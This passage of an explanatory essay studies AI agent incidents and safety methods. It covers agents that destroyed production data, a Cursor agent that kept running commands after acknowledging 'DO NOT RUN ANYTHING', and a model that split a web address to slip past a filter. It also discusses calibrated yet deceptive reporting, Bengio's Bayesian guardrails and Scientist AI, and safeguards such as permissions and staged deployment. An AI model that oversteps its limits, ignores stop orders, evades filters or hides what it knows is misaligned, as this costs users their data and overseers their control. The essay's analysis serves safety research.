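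Training may also influence what an apology contains. If people tend to approve of replies that accept blame, a model can learn to accept blame whether or not it remembers or ever had the thoughts it describes. The agent is then behaving like the human simulator, giving the explanation that the user will find convincing. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* similarly advised caution about the details because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

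Parts of a confession can still be checked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of the pages and files it opened would show whether that is true. The log could not show whether the agent had "guessed", as it also wrote, because that depends on what it believed at the time. Even if it did guess, it admitted to not checking, rather than to knowing that the live database would disappear.

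Researchers could test how informative these confessions are by giving a fresh copy of the model the record of a deletion, as if that copy had done it, and asking for an explanation. If the copy also writes that it "guessed", the original agent's statement is no evidence of what it was thinking. Researchers could also cut the record off just before the deletion and ask a copy what the command would destroy. A correct answer would suggest that a routine question could have prevented the harm, even if the agent had not considered the danger unprompted.

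An older incident that Crane mentions is better evidence that an agent was aware of a limit. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. Because the agent acknowledged the instruction before it acted, the acknowledgement cannot be hindsight. This is closest to case 5 (the agent knows, is open about it and acts anyway), although the agent acknowledged an order rather than a danger. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits.

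### Where access and backups mattered more

In each incident, narrower access or a better backup would have prevented or undone most of the loss, whatever the agent believed.

| Incident | What allowed the loss | What would have prevented or undone it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | A token for managing domains could also delete live data | A token limited to domains, or a delay before deletion |
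| Personal website, July | The agent could change the live database directly | Read-only access, or a separate test database |
| 48,218 files, September | A script could follow links from the copy to the original | Permission to change only the copy, or a version history stored elsewhere |
| Television series, October | A backup failed | A working backup, whoever deleted the show |
| Lecture notes, November | The agent could delete files unrelated to its task | Access to the old notes only; Dropbox's saved versions did undo the loss |

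At PocketOS, a token limited to domains would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had been completely sure it was safe. Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, and it extended this to direct commands after the incident.

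Restoring a backup recovers lost data but does not undo everything the loss caused. Railway recovered the data too late to help the customers who had arrived to collect their cars on Saturday.

### Collections of incidents

Individual stories give little idea of how often each kind of failure occurs, so several organisations collect them. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes the PocketOS deletion. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but Crane's account does not establish that the agent misunderstood the task. The summary also mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion and had restored partial service by then.

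Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera compiled the list itself and sells security products to companies that use AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. The list is a useful starting point for finding incidents, but it doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm.

Sorting incidents into the five cases would require the complete record of each session up to the harmful act, including the agent's written reasoning and its access permissions. The collection's maintainers would also need to correct entries when the reported facts change. A collection compiled from October's headlines would have counted the television series as damage by an AI agent.

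### What these reports leave out

Nobody knows how many agent runs passed without incident. If Cyera's 188 cases came from 10 million agent sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 53,000. If they came from a billion, it would be about 1 in 5 million. Developers can count harmless runs in their own tests, but only in situations they have chosen. The four incidents with the fullest accounts all involved Claude models. This does not show that Claude is more careless than its competitors, because we don't have figures for how much people use each company's agents.

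The reports are also a biased sample of the five cases. An agent that does damage and conceals it (case 1) may never be reported, while one that deletes everything and apologises is likely to attract attention. If an agent warns its user and the user stops it, there is no incident to report. The lack of clear examples of hidden knowledge is therefore only weak evidence that hidden knowledge is rare.

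None of the accounts includes evidence from the agent's activations. Users cannot read the activations of a model that runs on a company's servers, but the company could often reconstruct them later. Activations depend on the text the model has read and written, so running the same model on the full record of a session should closely reproduce them. If Anthropic still has the full record of the PocketOS deletion, it could in principle do this and look for signs that the model expected the live database to be deleted.

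Finally, all four incidents involved lost data, and in at least three of them the victims recovered much of it. Agents have done other kinds of harm during developers' tests, including breaking into outside companies' systems, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes. Even these harms are much less severe than the ones that matter most for this question, such as cutting off a city's power. An agent might be more careful when the danger is obvious, or more inclined to push ahead when stopping also seems dangerous, and we can't tell which is more likely from reports of deleted files.

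## What honesty and calibration cover together, and what they leave out

In most of the deletion incidents, the agents seem to have misjudged the danger or never thought of it, so honest reports of their beliefs probably wouldn't have warned anyone. In some of Anthropic's tests, the activations suggest that the model recognised what it was doing, and an honest report could have helped. The table shows what elicitation and calibration could do in each of the five cases if both worked well.

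| Case | Elicitation alone | Calibration alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knows and does not report | Yes: it brings out a belief that is already correct | No: the belief is accurate, but the agent still withholds it | Yes, through elicitation |
| 2. Has doubts and does not voice them | Partly: it brings out the doubt, but the agent's estimate may be wrong | Partly: training on stated confidence may bring the message closer to the doubt | Yes: operators receive an accurate estimate |
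| 3. Wrongly confident | No: the agent sincerely reports its error | Partly: lower confidence may make the agent stop or ask | Partly: operators also see the lower confidence if the agent does not act on it |
| 4. Never considers the harm | No: there is no belief to report | No: there is no probability to correct | Rarely: a routine question may prompt the thought |
| 5. Knows, is open about it and acts anyway | No: the agent already admits the danger | No: its estimate is already right | No, unless someone acts on the warning |

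### Why each depends on the other

Suppose the worn line on the power grid has a 25% chance of failing tonight, and the operators see only what the agent reports. If the agent believes the risk is 1% and honestly reports 1%, they let it proceed. If it correctly believes the risk is 25% but reports that the line is fine, they also let it proceed. They have a reason to stop the agent only if it estimates the risk correctly and reports that estimate.

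An agent trained only to give calibrated reports, with no check on whether they match its beliefs, can still hide a great deal. If it knows which 20 of 100 lines will fail, it could report a 20% risk for every line. These reports would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to stop, like the forecasts that gave every action a 27% chance of harm. The Brier score would penalise the agent's reports, but developers can compute it only for lines whose outcomes they later learn.

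A model can also be calibrated about the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that careful, calibrated inference does not prevent deception, because a model trained on text learns what people would write. If 95% of past status messages described the routing as normal, a model could correctly give a 95% chance that the next one will too. That forecast covers only what the message will say, so the operators can't use it to judge the state of the line.

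Dishonesty also makes calibration harder to measure. Developers usually judge an agent's beliefs by comparing its reports with what happens. If the agent distorts its reports, a poor record may come from poorly calibrated beliefs or from dishonest reporting, and the two problems need different remedies.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has the data to say how much harm the two methods could prevent together, but invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions: 40 in case 1, 20 each in cases 2 and 3, and 10 each in cases 4 and 5. Elicitation produces a warning for 80% of the actions in cases 1 and 2. Calibration produces one for half of the actions in case 3 and half of the case 2 actions that elicitation missed. Operators heed 90% of the warnings.

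| Case | Harmful actions | Warnings from elicitation | Further warnings from calibration | Actions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 12 | 54 |

The two methods together prevent 54 of the 100 actions. Of the other 46, 20 belong to cases 1 to 3 but produce no warning, 20 belong to cases 4 and 5, and 6 go ahead because the operators ignore a warning.

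Swapping the counts for cases 1 and 3, so that 20 agents know of the harm and 40 are wrongly confident, lowers the number of actions prevented only to about 49. The number falls much further if many agents never consider the harm. If the five cases contain 5, 5, 40, 40 and 10 actions, which is closer to the deletion incidents, the methods prevent about 26.

The operators' response matters just as much. With the original mix, if they heeded only half of the warnings, the total would fall from 54 to 30. The example leaves out false alarms, which are one reason operators might start to ignore warnings.

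### Why a share of incidents is not a share of catastrophic risk

The two methods stop 54 of the 100 actions in the first version of the example, but the share of harm they prevent depends on which actions they stop. Suppose 99 of the actions each do one unit of harm and the remaining one does 10,000. Preventing 54 of the small ones removes about half of one per cent of the total harm, whereas preventing the large one alone removes about 99%.

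Suppose one incident accounts for most of the expected harm. Under the invented rates, the two methods together have a 72% chance of stopping it if it belongs to case 1, 81% in case 2, 45% in case 3, and zero in cases 4 and 5. They could therefore remove most of the expected harm or almost none of it while preventing the same number of incidents.

Catastrophes may also involve a different mix of cases than ordinary incidents. An agent that hides what it is doing can continue longer before anyone stops it, which would make case 1 more common among the worst outcomes. But the worst outcomes may also come from unfamiliar situations, where agents are more likely to be wrongly confident or overlook the danger.

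The methods also might not work as well on catastrophes. Elicitation is least reliable when people cannot check the answer, and calibration when the situation is unlike those in training. Both conditions seem more likely in a catastrophe than in a routine database repair, so a success rate measured on everyday incidents is probably too high for catastrophes.

### A bound on the probability of harm

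Some researchers have proposed checking an agent's actions with a separate system that is both honest and calibrated. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has led much of this work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) aims for a guardrail that would block an action when an upper bound on the probability that it causes harm exceeds a chosen limit.

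The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right, though we don't know which. If every theory fits the data equally well, the only safe course is to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, because the true probability cannot be higher. When some theories fit better than others, the guardrail can ignore the members with the least plausible theories.

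To do this, the system gives each theory a weight. It starts with a prior probability for the theory and multiplies it by how well the theory predicted the data. After rescaling so that all the weights add up to one, the result is the theory's posterior probability. The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory i only if

weight of i ≥ α × (weight of i + weights of all more probable theories),

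where α is a number between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the worn line, again with invented numbers.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of failure tonight | Weight as a share of itself and all more probable theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 90% | 0.01% | 100% |
| The line is worn | 9% | 30% | 9.1% |
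| The line is cracked | 1% | 90% | 1% |

The weighted average of the three chances is 3.6%. If the operators accept risks of up to 5%, a guardrail that used the average would let the agent load the line. With α at 5%, the system keeps the first two theories, so the bound is 30% and the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.4%, the system keeps all three, and the bound rises to 90%.

A lower α gives a stronger guarantee. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability of harm stays at or below the bound, at every step and for every action considered, with a probability of at least

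1 − α / (prior probability of the true theory).

If the true theory started with a prior of 10%, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 50% when α is 5%, but 96% when α is 0.4%. If its prior was one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million for a 95% guarantee, and the guardrail would have to take some extremely implausible theories into account.

This result holds even when the data depend on what the agent has done. The paper has a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging world. After enough data, the system needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the proof does not give the number of observations needed.

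The weighted average is the calibrated estimate if the weights are right. The bound is deliberately too high, which makes the guardrail somewhat less calibrated but protects against being wrongly confident.

### What the bound costs and assumes

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simple simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten slot machines and had to learn how much each one paid. A payout above a set level made the machine explode and ended the episode, so the best-paying machines were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each.

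When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every choice, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When α was close to one, explosions were frequent. For choices with a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the danger. At middle values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the plain average.

One guardrail in the test used the true probabilities, which it would not have in practice. Even so, explosions were common when it allowed any choice with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five choices at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk below 1% over those 25 choices would require a limit of about 0.04% per choice. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far stricter limit, and stricter limits block more safe actions.

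The bound also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If none of the guardrail's theories allows for worn lines, the bound could be tiny on the night the line burns out. The guardrail would then have the same fault as an agent in case 4. The guardrail must also calculate the weights accurately, and exact calculation is far from feasible for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues list this calculation among six open problems, along with avoiding excessive caution, expressing harm in ordinary language, and stopping the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

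The problem of eliciting latent knowledge appears here too. One theory might take the harm variable to mean "harm has occurred", and another might take it to mean "someone has recorded harm". As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, just as a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers in training. If a record is wrong, the theory about records will fit the data better.

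With a low enough α, however, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first false record and uses the higher of their two estimates. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This caution avoids part of the elicitation problem, but only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

### Scientist AI

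The 2025 paper describes a more ambitious design, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. When the system reads an inspection report, it treats "the inspector wrote that the line is sound" as the observation, and "the line is sound" and "the inspector was careless" as two possible causes. The developers hope this separation will let them ask about the line itself and get an answer that does not merely imitate what people write.

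As a guardrail, the system would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio and colleagues consider overconfidence itself a hazard. Ordinary training can settle on one of two equally good explanations even if the other predicts disaster, while a Bayesian system would give weight to both.

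In principle, such a guardrail could help in all five cases. It assesses the action itself, so it does not rely on the agent to recognize or admit the danger, and it can block an agent that would openly go ahead. But the guardrail must have the relevant information, such as the maintenance log, and Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The operators would also need to know that the guardrail was honest and well calibrated, just as they did with the agent.

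Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous guardrail. They use "honest" in a broader sense than usual, to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Their main result is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If dangerous predictors made up at most one in a billion of any group, and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper does not measure R or C for a real system.

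Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate danger many times, in a consistent pattern. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing pushes it towards that pattern.

This argument mainly protects against a predictor that pursues a hidden goal, and it covers very little recklessness. If a guardrail misjudges one worn line, the line still burns out, even though the error was isolated and not strategic. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

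### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Friedl and colleagues also apply their impossibility theorem to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. A predictor without goals could still learn to estimate what a careful inspector would conclude about the line instead of whether the line is sound.

Bengio and colleagues, including Francis Rhys Ward, who co-led the impossibility paper, accept that they have only partly solved the problem. Their design requires the system to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language and give each a probability. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, which makes it harder to attach a reassuring explanation to an unrelated answer. But the system might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and this method would not reveal them.

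The design also relies on simplicity. One fact about a line can explain the inspector's report, the repair bill and the temperature readings, so a system that favours compact explanations should learn to reason about the line. If so, training favours one way of answering over the other, and the theorem's key assumption fails. This hope is reasonable, but Christiano and colleagues described situations in which a preference for simplicity favours the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues treat the hope as something researchers must test, and they have not yet specified a working method for separating claims from facts in the training data.

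### How much mistakes matter

If mistakes rarely cause catastrophes, researchers should concentrate on agents that know what they are doing, and elicitation deserves priority over calibration. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which they define as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, so they left mistakes out of the rest of their safety plan.

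They argue that a mistake has no adversary behind it. Where attackers are a concern, defences already have to withstand deliberate attempts to cause harm, so they should also stop accidents. Elsewhere, ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They acknowledge that this is partly because they set a high bar for what counts as severe harm.

The argument applies to cases 3 and 4, and not to recklessness as a whole, because their definitions count knowing harm as misalignment.

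Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could plausibly do severe harm. An AI scientist might develop a dangerous technology without realising what it could do, and competition might push armed forces to use AI when the stakes are extreme. They also concede that mistakes become more harmful as systems act more independently. An agent may lack information that people pass on by word of mouth, as doctors often do. An agent working on a small part of a large task may not know the reasons behind the whole task.

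In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi accepts that ordinary practices can deal with many mistakes and that one paper doesn't have to cover everything. But thezvi expects mistakes to become increasingly important for a long time, and thinks someone needs a plan for them. That is more a prediction than an argument, and there are stronger reasons to doubt that mistakes are a minor risk.

One factor is the number of decisions that agents will make. Suppose human operators make 10,000 risky decisions a day, and one in 100 million leads to a disaster. There would be a disaster about every 27 years. If equally careful agents made 10 million such decisions a day, there would be one about every ten days. Agents also act faster than people can intervene, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. A defender of the DeepMind view could reply that a large number of decisions also exposes common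 faults quickly, which gives engineers more chances to fix them before a disaster.

That reply is weaker for untested situations. Safety engineers can analyse hazards in advance, but they also learn much from accidents and near misses. Shah and colleagues themselves say that developers must decide how to prevent severe harms before observing them. If an agent faces a new combination of events, its record and the engineers' experience may both be poor guides.

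Shared errors may be the most serious problem. Suppose 20 utilities use AI agents, and on a very hot evening each agent has a 1% chance of overloading a vital line. If the errors are independent, three or more lines fail together on about one evening in a thousand. If all 20 run on the same model and err from the same cause, all 20 lines fail together on one evening in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but neighbouring grids could cover for only one or two lost lines, not 20. A second copy of the model would be a poor check, because it would probably make the same error.

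This shows that the low estimate depends on people actually applying safety engineering to AI agents, a condition that Shah and colleagues state themselves. It doesn't show that mistakes are as dangerous as misalignment. The estimate is most convincing for industries that already have breakers, inspectors and accident investigations, and less so for a company that gives a new agent full access to its live systems, as several victims of data deletion had done. Businesses also face the pressure to deploy early that worries DeepMind in military settings.

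### Safeguards that do not depend on what the agent believes

Agents that never consider the harm (case 4), or that admit it and go ahead (case 5), need other safeguards. Many of these safeguards also help when elicitation or calibration fails in the other cases.

Case 5 comes partly from a fault in the agent's learned priorities, so developers can try to correct it in training. They can give the agent tasks that it can finish only by crossing a limit, and reward it for stopping and explaining why. They also need to remove tasks that reward bypassing a block. The agent must learn to respect the limit even when it calculates that crossing it would be worthwhile, because that calculation may be wrong. However, agents trained this way may respect limits only in situations like those in training, and may refuse useful work.

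An automatic hold would make better use of an agent's honesty. Before each risky action, a program would ask the agent whether it expects any damage, and delay the action if the answer is yes. In the invented example, if this worked for 90% of the actions in case 5, it would raise the total number of harmful actions prevented from 54 to 63. The hold needs no advance in elicitation, because these agents already answer truthfully.

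Permissions don't depend on the agent's answers. If the grid's switching system blocks any load above the limit in the maintenance log, the agent can't exceed that limit, whether or not it read the log. This is one of the "shields" that Shah and colleagues recommend. Their example is an AI system that cooled data centres while other software kept conditions within safe limits. As an example of keeping AI out of a decision altogether, they mention that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

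A shield stops only the dangers that its designers thought of. If they overlooked worn lines, as the agent did, the switching system will allow the load. Independent checks reduce this risk if the checker differs from the agent in relevant ways. A person with experience of old power lines, or a physical simulation, is more likely to catch the error than another copy of the same model reading the same log.

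Reversible actions can help even when nobody has foreseen the danger. The agent could raise the load on the line by a tenth, wait while sensors measure the line's temperature, and return to the old routing if it overheats. Instead of deleting files, an agent could move them to a store that keeps them for a month. But some actions cannot be divided or undone, and a slow response may do harm when a city is about to lose power.

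Staged deployment limits how far an unforeseen error can spread. A utility could use the agent in one small region before using it across the whole grid, much as developers of self-driving cars moved gradually to harder conditions. Utilities could also stagger updates to their agents so that a new error does not reach all of them on the same evening. A fault that appears only in a rare heatwave may still go undetected through every stage.

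Suppose these safeguards together blocked half of all harmful actions, whatever the agent believed. In the invented example, they would prevent 50 of the 100 actions alone and 77 when combined with elicitation and calibration. The second figure assumes that the safeguards would also block half of the actions that elicitation and calibration miss. That may be too optimistic, since an unfamiliar danger could defeat all of these protections.

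Capable agents may also get around the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 split up a web address to get past a filter, and the agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody had meant it to use. thezvi expects access restrictions to fail against sufficiently capable systems. Operators can therefore use elicitation to protect the safeguards, by asking the agent whether it is working around a block. The agent may answer that correctly even when it does not know whether the safeguard will work.
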